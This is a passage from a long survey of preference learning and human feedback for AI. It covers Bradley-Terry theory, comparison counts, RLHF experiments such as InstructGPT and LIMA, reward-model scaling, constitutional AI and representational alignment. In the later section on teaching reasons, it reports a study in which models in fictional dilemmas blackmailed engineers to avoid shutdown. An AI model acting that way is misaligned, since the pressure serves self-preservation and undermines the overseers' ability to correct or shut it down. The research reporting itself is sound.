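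Adding images has not closed the gap so far. The 2025 track for text and images received one entry, which did not beat the organizers' models, and Takmaz and colleagues found that models trained on both did worse on grammar. This is weak evidence about the value of sight, because captioned photographs differ greatly from what a child sees while people talk to her. Ganescu and colleagues also argue that the preprocessed images in the challenge limited the models' performance. Captioned images also don't provide the kind of correction that children in Dahl's study got when their mothers stopped them halfway through climbing onto the table.

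Models trained on the words children hear can also generalize differently from children. To turn "The boy who is tall can run" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule would move the first such verb, "is", and produce the ungrammatical "Is the boy who tall can run?" Many ordinary questions fit both rules. Padovani and colleagues describe an experiment by Yedetore and colleagues in which models trained on CHILDES did not reliably learn the correct rule and tended to follow the simpler one.

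## The theory of how many comparisons preference learning needs

Feedback taught small models little about the world. But if a learner already has the concepts it needs and only has to learn what people prefer, statistical theory can estimate how many comparisons that takes. It also identifies errors that no number of comparisons will correct.

### What one comparison reveals

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a number, its reward r, and sets the probability that a person prefers option A to option B at

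P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Suppose a household robot can say to a guest "Would you mind taking your shoes off?" or "Shoes off." If the polite request has a reward of 2 and the curt one a reward of 1, then 73 people in 100 should prefer the polite one. The other 27 may have different tastes or may have answered carelessly, and the formula treats both cases alike.

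Because people don't all agree, one answer carries less than the one bit a yes-or-no question can provide. If the learner starts with no idea which option is better, and a person picks the better one with probability p, the answer carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about which one that is.

| Reward gap | People who pick the better option | Bits per answer | Answers per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
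| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 6 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 1.4 |

The last column applies when each answer is about a different pair. Answers about the same pair partly repeat one another, so to identify the better greeting 95 percent of the time, a majority vote needs 11 people when the gap is 1 and about 43 when the gap is 0.5.

### More features need more comparisons

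A robot can phrase a greeting in countless ways, and nobody could compare them all. The theory therefore assumes that the reward depends on a limited number of features, such as how polite a greeting is and how clean it keeps the floor. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the case where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner chooses the weights that make the observed answers most probable. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in its weights is at most

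C × √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many for the same error. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The factor C grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. When one option is far better, nearly everyone picks it, so their answers give little information about how much better it is. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) prove a tighter bound in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the exponential factor rather than its square.

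These results assume that the features are already right. Zhu and colleagues treat them as known and fixed, and note that in practice they usually come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. n does not count the pretraining text. If no feature separates a repairer from a guest, the learner will settle on the best weights for the features it has, and further comparisons will only make its estimates of those weights more precise. The room-only learner had the same problem with its shoe rule.

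The comparisons must also cover the options the learner might later choose. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which a learner that picks the one with the highest estimated reward gets, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best option gives, however many comparisons it has. An option that people have rarely compared can get a high estimate by luck, and the learner then picks it. If the learner instead scores every option at the low end of its plausible range, the shortfall shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Developers do something similar when they penalize a language model for moving far from its original behavior.

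### Choosing which questions to ask

A learner that chooses its questions can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to rank K options and people never make mistakes. There are K! possible rankings and each answer provides at most one bit, so the learner needs at least log₂(K!) answers, which is on the order of K log K. For 100 options, that is 525. Sorting comes close to this minimum. The learner compares each new option with the middle one of those already ranked, then with the middle one of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 573 questions for 100 options.

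Random questions are much less efficient. Two neighbors in the ranking have no option between them, so only a direct comparison can settle their order, and the learner has to wait for that pair to come up. Drawing pairs at random until all 4,950 have appeared takes about 45,000 draws on average, or on the order of K² log K. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same growth rate for learning a ranking from yes-or-no comparisons. They add that K scores would be enough if a judge scored each option directly, and they use a language model as that judge. Mistakes in real answers raise all these numbers, especially for neighbors with nearly equal rewards.

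Children have some control over their questions too, since a toddler who tries something new may get an answer about it.

If the options have features, the learner can ask about the pair whose difference in features its earlier questions covered least. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) focuses on the reward differences that matter most for improving the model's behavior. The robot doesn't need to know which of two rude greetings is ruder if it will never use either. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues choose questions in batches, so that several people can answer at once. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the number of labels that depends on the particular problem, whereas many earlier bounds cover only the worst case.

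In experiments with language models, results vary on how much it helps to choose which comparisons to label. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a model trained on a fixed set of 200,000. Extrapolating, they expect a million labels to match a billion. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or beat the results from standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labeled data. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit over random selection.

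The results may differ because the experiments used different baselines. Asghari and colleagues kept updating their models as labels arrived but compared them with a model trained on data collected beforehand, so some of their tenfold gain could come from the updating. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, both methods collected data during training, which isolated the effect of choosing questions. However, the paper tested only one way of choosing them and no model with more than 7 billion parameters. It suggests that the models had already gained so much from pretraining that careful selection could add little.

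### Wide margins and connected comparisons

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies two quantities that determine how many comparisons a learner needs. One is connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the options that matter. If people compare polite greetings with one another and curt greetings with one another, but never a polite one with a curt one, the learner can add the same amount, however large, to the reward of every curt greeting without contradicting any answer. The other quantity is the margin, the difference in reward between two options. With a wide margin, the learner can misjudge both rewards somewhat and still put the options in the right order.

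These two goals can conflict. Developers often generate N responses to a prompt, pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N widens the margins but reduces connectivity, because nearly every comparison then involves one of the very best responses and few comparisons link the mediocre ones to each other. In a simulation, larger N worked better when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent.

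With responses from a Llama model, 2,048 comparisons that used the best of 16 were as useful as 8,192 that used the better of two. Whether this reduces the labeling work depends on how people find the best of 16. A knockout tournament with 16 entrants has 15 matches, so the 2,048 comparisons would take 30,720 judgments, well over 8,192. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that a simple tournament needs only log₂ N comparisons, which would be four, but four is the number of rounds. Using the best of 16 reduces the work only if a judge can pick out the best response at a glance. In this experiment, an existing reward model picked it.

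The choice of candidates also matters. When Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models to recognize harmful responses, adding low-scoring candidates improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. They explain that flawed but harmless responses fall between the harmful and the acceptable ones, and so widen the margin between them. Developers teaching a robot to recognize rudeness would therefore want many examples of greetings that are awkward but not rude.

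### Rewards that fit the same answers

Even unlimited data can leave several reward functions equally consistent with everything people chose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible for various kinds of data. The ambiguity is often harmless, because the same actions are best under all the remaining reward functions.

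People who never make mistakes can be less informative than people who do. Suppose everyone agrees that it is best if a guest takes his boots off cheerfully, worse if he keeps them on, and worst if he leaves offended. Perfectly consistent answers reveal this order but not the distances between the outcomes. The rewards could be 1, 0 and −1, or 1, 0 and −10. If asking him to take his boots off works 80 percent of the time and offends him otherwise, the robot should ask under the first set of rewards (an average of 0.6, against 0 for saying nothing) and say nothing under the second (an average of −1.2 for asking).

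Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can infer how far apart two outcomes are from how often people disagree about them. If the gap between the last two outcomes is 1, 27 percent of people will prefer the offended guest, and if it is 10, about one person in 22,000 will. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on people making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes. Measuring a large gap can also take a huge amount of data, since even with a gap of 9, only about one person in 8,100 would prefer the offended guest.

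Learning from demonstrations creates a different ambiguity. Suppose a robot watches a host ask guests to take off their shoes, in a house where half of them comply. The host's decision to ask depends only on the average reward, so the robot can't distinguish a reward of 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal from a reward of −1 for compliance and 2 for refusal, since both average 0.5. In a house where every guest complies, the first reward makes asking worth 1 and the second makes it worth −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from such data can take any value wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one.

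Comparisons avoid this problem if people judge the two outcomes separately. But they still don't determine the reward for anything that could not happen during training, such as the arrival of an ambulance crew. According to Skalse and colleagues, if new situations are very different from those in training, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people can rank any two options. But a parent might refuse to say whether a clean floor matters more than a grandmother's comfort. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that researchers usually discard such answers, although they show where two goals conflict. Their model lets people answer that neither option is better overall, and learns a separate reward for each goal. This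 makes the rewards harder to estimate, because the learner can get stuck on a set of rewards that is not the best fit.

### Telling values from mistakes

People sometimes choose things they don't want. A learner that infers values from behavior therefore has to work out which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't do this from behavior alone. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and lapses. For any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward.

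Suppose a father takes his boots off at the door on weekends but leaves them on after a late shift. At least four explanations predict this pattern.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| A clean floor | Sensibly, except that he forgets his boots when he is tired |
| A muddy floor | As if he wanted a clean one, with the same lapses |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
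| To do exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly |

A robot that accepted the first explanation would remind him about his boots after a late shift, and one that accepted the second would bring in mud. Watching him for another year wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all four predict the same behavior every evening.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation in this kind of problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that predicts what the father does must contain enough information to generate his behavior, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior. The last two explanations add only a few instructions to a description of the behavior, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs, one on the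 reward and one on the planner, so it is almost exactly as simple.

They argue that the true explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. People disagree about this across cultures, and even with their own earlier judgments. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

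One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. A law that simply lists everything that happens also fits the history of the universe, yet preferring simple theories has served physics well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. The choice matters for preferences because a machine that acts on them would do opposite things for a man who wants a clean floor and a man who wants a muddy one.

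Critics also question whether the true explanation is more complex than its rivals. People do have goals and make plans, so the shortest program that generates their behavior might work by representing both. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the true explanation is more complex as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. But even if the critics are right, favoring simpler explanations does little to rule out the reversed one. If the two minus signs add three bits to the program, the reversed explanation starts out one-eighth as likely as the true one, and no observation of behavior will change those odds.

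A learner could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker, Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in the game. She may want his money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer who could see that she was calculating her odds from her cards would know she wanted the money. But the observer would need to know which part of her thinking represents the cards, and nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain.

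Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few of these, with enough data, will suffice. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions. The three-year-olds apparently used one when they inferred no rule from an act that an adult had marked as an accident.

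The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people make mistakes at random and make fewer of them when one option is much better. If the people comparing a model's answers consistently choose the more confident one, even when it is wrong, a reward model trained on their choices will treat confidence as something they value. More comparisons from the same people will only make that mistaken estimate more precise.

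## Training experiments on how much human feedback large models need

The theory assumes that a learner already has the right features and only has to learn how much weight to give each. Experiments on real systems show how far pretraining provides those features. These experiments used anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions of human judgments.

### Early experiments, from simulated robots to chatbots

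In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught simulated robots to move by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers while the robot practiced whatever the model scored highly. For eight standard tasks, they used 700 human comparisons per task, which took less than an hour at three to five seconds each. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach a backflip, which had no obvious hand-written reward. At the rate Dahl observed, a toddler would receive 700 corrections in about a week.

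The robots had no pretraining, so the comparisons had to convey the whole goal. But the goals of the standard tasks were simple formulas involving distances, positions and speeds. People judged less than 1 percent of what the robots did, and the robots learned to move by practicing in simulation.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had already learned language and many facts from text. They used about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by people, and 33,000 prompts for which about 40 contractors ranked the model's outputs. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs and produced 6 to 36 comparisons, so the total was between 200,000 and 1.2 million.

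The number of comparisons overstates how much information the rankings contain. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons but at most about 18.5 bits of information (log₂ 9!), because if A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfit to its training examples and did worse on new ones.

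The resulting model was called InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Over 96 percent of the prompts were in English, yet InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in other languages. That ability must have come largely from pretraining.

The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by the labelers they had learned from and 69.6 percent of choices by other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time, which limits how well any model can predict an individual's choices. The limit would be about 73 percent if some pairs were obvious and labelers chose at random on the rest, and about 84 percent if every pair was equally hard. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly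 their labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without using any human comparisons of answers. They then had people compare the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. People judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and as good as or better than that of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback 65 percent of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

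The figure of 1,000 does not include the human judgments that went into choosing the examples. Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the researchers took only top answers with a score of at least 10. A score is the votes for an answer minus the votes against, so these answers alone represent at least 4,000 net votes. In a test with a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

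### Whether post-training selects or teaches

Zhou and colleagues explain their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. A pretrained model has read helpful replies, rude replies and advertisements, and can continue a document in any of these styles. A thousand helpful answers may be enough to show it which one to use. In support of this, LIMA could hold a conversation even though its training examples contained no conversations, and adding 30 of them made it much better at conversing.

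Critics of the hypothesis note that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the two sides disagree partly because nobody had defined the claim precisely. They measured the length of the shortest program that can get a model to a given score, and their results support a weaker version of the hypothesis. Models with only pretraining could reach strong performance, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. LIMA's training text is roughly three megabytes, so a thousand examples would be far too few when the program needed is at the upper end of that range.

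*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis by giving a pretrained model only the superficial changes from post-training, essentially changes in word choice. The resulting model matched the fully trained model on safety and on avoiding toxic language, but not on grade-school math or on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

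The finding that safety is superficial matters for norms. It may mean that models already know from pretraining which requests are harmful and only need to learn to refuse them. But the safety tests may also be so easy that a model can pass by learning only the wording of a refusal. LIMA's results give some reason to suspect this. Its training set contained 13 examples of how to handle toxic or malicious requests, and it responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts. However, it responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit.

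In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the same idea to character. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a few examples of considerate behavior could bring out a character who also follows norms the examples never mentioned. A few examples of bad behavior could likewise bring out a character who breaks other norms too. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains.

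### What more comparisons add

With reward models, researchers can test more directly how much data matters, because they can change the number of comparisons and keep everything else the same. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters, supplying the comparisons and scoring the answers the small models picked.

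The quality of those answers rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow growth. A simplified model shows why. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the learner knows nothing about answers it has not seen compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, the learner can choose among about 2pM answers it knows something about. The best of m random draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average, so even a perfect learner gains no more than

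σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

If this law holds, the reward models would need about 1.2 billion comparisons to improve again by as much as they did between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the results for the smallest reward model almost as well and gives 150 million. Both numbers are far beyond the range that Aouad and colleagues tested.

More data also makes it safer to rely on a reward model. When the model is trained on few comparisons, using it to choose from a very large number of answers can make the results worse, because the top-scoring answer is often one it has overrated by chance. Aouad and colleagues calculate that developers can let a language model move further from its original behavior as comparisons accumulate, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

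Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on judgments by real people, using 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers in which one answer had a higher score. With more data, models of every size got better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, also got better at recognizing correct answers in subjects like math and programming. But none improved steadily at predicting subjective preferences, where the largest leveled off after about three million pairs.

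Answer length was part of the reason. Early in training, a reward model was right 82 percent of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. It had learned to favor longer answers because people usually preferred them. More data gradually weakened this bias, but some raters in the subjective tests apparently favored longer answers too, so a reward model with less of the bias could agree with them less often.

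Wang and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on three existing preference datasets of different sizes. The table shows how often the model picked the right answer, adjusted for length and formatting. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that Chatbot Arena users preferred | 63.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
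| Correct answer to a math problem | 71.0% | 71.8% | 79.0% |
| Answer without planted flaws | 78.9% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Less harmful answer | 72.7% | 69.7% | 62.9% |

The model trained on more than a hundred times as many pairs matched Chatbot Arena users' preferences only three percentage points more often, and it scored ten points lower on this test of harmlessness. The datasets differ in more than size, so the extra data may not have caused the lower score, and scores on another safety test hardly changed. Still, a large general collection of preferences can evidently be poor training data for a particular norm.

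Careful selection can make up for having fewer comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In an earlier trial with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on their starting model. After filtering, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best previous open one, which had 70 billion. The discarded pairs also became useful once the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

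Their final reward models agreed with Chatbot Arena users up to 80 percent of the time, compared with at most 68 percent for the earlier models in their main comparison. The plateau that Wang and colleagues found may therefore be due more to their forum data than to a limit on how well a model can predict people's tastes.

The quality of the human judgments depended on the information and tools the raters had. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when raters also had notes on what the user seemed to want, and 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol with search engines and other tools. In a related test, filtering by language models without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

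As with LIMA, producing the small dataset took a lot of other work. Liu and colleagues selected those 290,000 pairs from a much larger pool, using human-verified labels to guide the filtering and language models to carry it out.

### Principles and reasons in place of labels

If a model already understands a rule's wording, stating the rule can replace many human comparisons. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this idea in constitutional AI, a method they introduced in 2022. The model writes an answer, criticizes it according to a written principle and revises it, and developers then train the model on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices help train a reward model. In the original work, people supplied the comparisons for helpfulness but not those for harmlessness.

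Researchers can also infer principles from comparisons. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis and colleagues had a language model suggest principles that might explain a set of preferences. They kept those that best predicted the choices, then checked how many of the choices a model could reproduce from the short list alone. Such a list makes a dataset easier to inspect, but it may not contain the raters' real reasons. "Prefer the more thorough answer" and "prefer the longer answer" will usually lead to the same choice, just as different reward functions can fit the same comparisons.

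In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, replacing a list of separate principles. The new document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

One argument for giving reasons is that the same demonstrations can fit several of them. A robot that watches a host ask a hundred guests to take off their shoes can't tell whether the host cares about mud or about respect for the house. If the robot is told that the reason is mud, it can infer that a guest in clean slippers may keep them on. Anthropic's proposal, model spec midtraining, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on many synthetic documents about its principles and the reasons for them. Demonstrations then teach it to act on those principles.

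Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect of adding reasons to training responses. An earlier Anthropic study had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, where some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. According to Clauday's summary of the new report, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses alone reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the same responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3 percent.

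In another of the report's datasets, an AI advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test. Training a model on reasons may therefore reduce the data it needs as well as help it generalize.

This is more direct evidence for the value of giving reasons than the reports from German mothers who reasoned with their children, because the researchers controlled the models' training data. But it comes from a developer testing its own models, and the responses with deliberation also gave the model more text to learn from. There is little other research to check it against. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes character training, which aims to give a model stable traits and values, as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

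### Learning one person's preferences

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons learns something like their average preference. To adapt to one person from a few answers, a system can start with a prior over users that reflects which preferences tend to go together.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system that learns these patterns from complete profiles of simulated users, about 4,000 in each of four subject areas. It then asks each new user five questions. If a user says she doesn't want a conversational tone, the system raises its estimate of the probability that she wants formal definitions, and may ask about those next.

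The researchers scored the answers on a scale where 0 meant an answer written without any information about preferences and 100 meant one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The system scored 77 to 87, depending on the subject. Answers written for the average user, without asking any questions, scored 72 to 82. The five questions added only four to six points, so most of the benefit came from data about other people. A much larger model that learned what to ask by trial and error did worse than the no-question average in three of the four subjects.

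Two studies tested personalization with real people. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons, and the system adapted answers from GPT-4o to their preferences. The volunteers preferred the adapted answers to the originals 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. *FSPO* (2025), which used a different method, reports that people preferred personalized answers to unpersonalized ones 70 percent of the time. Fifteen comparisons provide at most 15 bits of information about a volunteer, so most of the first system's information about possible preferences must have come from the features it learned beforehand.

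A system can also build its prior while in use. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) describes a simulated tutor that chooses among six teaching styles. It starts with no preference data and learns from each student's session what later students might like. With new students and topics, the tutor avoided 44 to 48 percent of the excess loss from picking pairs of styles at random.

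A prior over users helps least with people who are unlike most others. For them, a strong prior can do harm, because five answers may not be enough to overcome it. These systems also learn mostly about things like tone and level of detail, where a wrong guess does little harm. Knowing that someone would like a short answer doesn't show whether other people would find it acceptable.

### Familiar prompts and new situations

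Most of these results measure how often raters prefer a model's answers, or how often a reward model agrees with raters, on prompts similar to those in training. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from new customers, but these prompts came from the same service as the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 43 of the prompts had a training example in a somewhat similar format. LIMA failed on 12 percent of the 50 prompts and on 20 percent of a set of 20 prompts unlike its training examples, but the samples are too small to show a reliable difference.

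Higher accuracy on one set of comparisons doesn't always carry over to another. Liu and colleagues examined 31 open reward models and found that raising the score on RewardBench, a standard test, from about 80 to over 90 percent did not consistently improve scores on seven newer tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends also judging a reward model by the behavior that results from using it.

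Good behavior in a test can also fail to carry over to other situations. According to a passage from Anthropic's report that MarketNews reposted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test after training on similar artificial scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training.

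## Experiments that give machines human-like representations and biases

After a parent objects to boots on the carpet, a child has to decide whether slippers are similar enough to boots for the rule to apply. A machine that groups footwear differently from people would apply the same correction to different cases. Representational alignment is how closely a model's similarity judgments match people's. Some researchers have tried to increase this alignment, and others have tried to give machines human-like inductive biases more directly, to see whether the machines then need less data or generalize better. Most of this work concerns vision or grammar, and only a little concerns values.

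### Learning values from a table of similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether representational alignment helps a machine learn values. They adapted 50 descriptions of actions from the ETHICS dataset, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party." Twenty Americans rated how ethical each action was on a scale from 0 to 100. Other groups of 20 rated the actions for nine more qualities, including fairness, loyalty and difficulty. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, giving more than 20 judgments for each of the 1,225 pairs. The similarity survey did not mention ethics.

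The learner worked from a similarity matrix, a table with a number for every pair of actions, and never saw the descriptions. Wynn and colleagues made one matrix from each of 20 language models and measured how well it correlated with people's. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best match was loose. In the learning phase, the learner made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received a noisy version of people's rating after each choice. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

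The learner predicted the rating of a new action from its similarity to the actions it already knew:

predicted rating = Σ α(i) × k(i, new).

Here, k(i, new) is the similarity between known action i and the new one. The learner sets the weights α so that the same formula reproduces the ratings of the known actions.

Suppose people rate tracking in mud at −1 and wiping one's feet at +1. If the two actions have a similarity of 0 to each other and 1 to themselves, their weights are −1 and +1. People might judge wearing clean slippers indoors to have a similarity of 0.2 to tracking in mud and 0.7 to wiping one's feet, which gives a predicted rating of 0.5. A machine that groups actions by whether the person has anything on their feet might reverse the two similarities and predict −0.5. An error in a similarity changes the prediction by the error times the corresponding weight, so predictions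 tend to get worse as the machine's similarities move further from people's.

Errors in the similarities among the 25 known actions also do some harm, because they change the weights. But the learner gets ratings for those actions, so it can partly correct for these errors. Wynn and colleagues therefore predicted that the similarities between known and new actions would matter most, and found that they did. The table shows the correlation between how closely a similarity matrix matched people's and the average rating of the actions the learner chose.

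| Quality | Learning phase, all pairs | New actions, all pairs | New actions, known–new pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
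| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard. Learners with better-matched matrices also chose fewer unethical actions (those rated below 50) from the new set, with a correlation of −0.69. They chose slightly more unethical actions in the learning phase, but Wynn and colleagues found that these were mostly rated just below 50 and that the learners chose far fewer seriously bad ones.

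Language models differ in many ways, so a model whose similarities match people's could be better at ethics for some other reason. Wynn and colleagues therefore gradually shifted each model's similarity matrix toward people's, and every model's results improved. This is better evidence that the similarities themselves helped.

### When a human-like representation doesn't help

Wynn and colleagues also ran over 2,300 simulations with 50 imaginary actions, each with a random moral score. They treated actions with closer scores as more similar, then replaced some of the values in the similarity matrix with random ones. Across three kinds of learner, alignment correlated with average reward at 0.65 to 0.75 and with the number of immoral choices at −0.70 to −0.80. When alignment was low enough, learners did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately.

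The simulations are less informative about how quickly a real machine could learn values. The researchers calculated the undamaged matrix from the moral scores, so it already placed the actions in moral order, and the learner only had to find out which end was best.

As a control, Wynn and colleagues replaced the ethical ratings with the length of each description in characters. They also built a matrix in which descriptions of similar length counted as similar. The table gives the average score of the learner's choices, on a scale from 0 to 100.

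| What the learner was rewarded for | Phase | People's matrix | Text-length matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical actions | Learning | 80 | 44 |
| Ethical actions | New actions | 71 | 52 |
| Long descriptions | Learning | 70 | 80 |
| Long descriptions | New actions | 48 | 44 |

In the learning phase, each matrix worked better for the task it suited, so people's matrix was not better for learning in general. This pattern did not fully hold for new actions, where the text-length matrix did slightly worse than people's even at predicting length. Wynn and colleagues say the text-length matrix's results depended heavily on which actions were in each set.

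A thousand choices among 25 actions average 40 ratings per action, too many to count as few-shot learning, which means learning from a handful of examples. The experiment shows how well values carry over to new actions once the learner knows the old actions thoroughly. The thousand choices also don't include the text that the language models needed to produce their similarities.

Current chatbots may gain little from representational alignment on a task this easy. When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models read the descriptions and choose actions themselves, most made less than one immoral choice on average. Across the models, representational alignment had a correlation of only 0.10 with average reward.

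### Vision models that see more as people do

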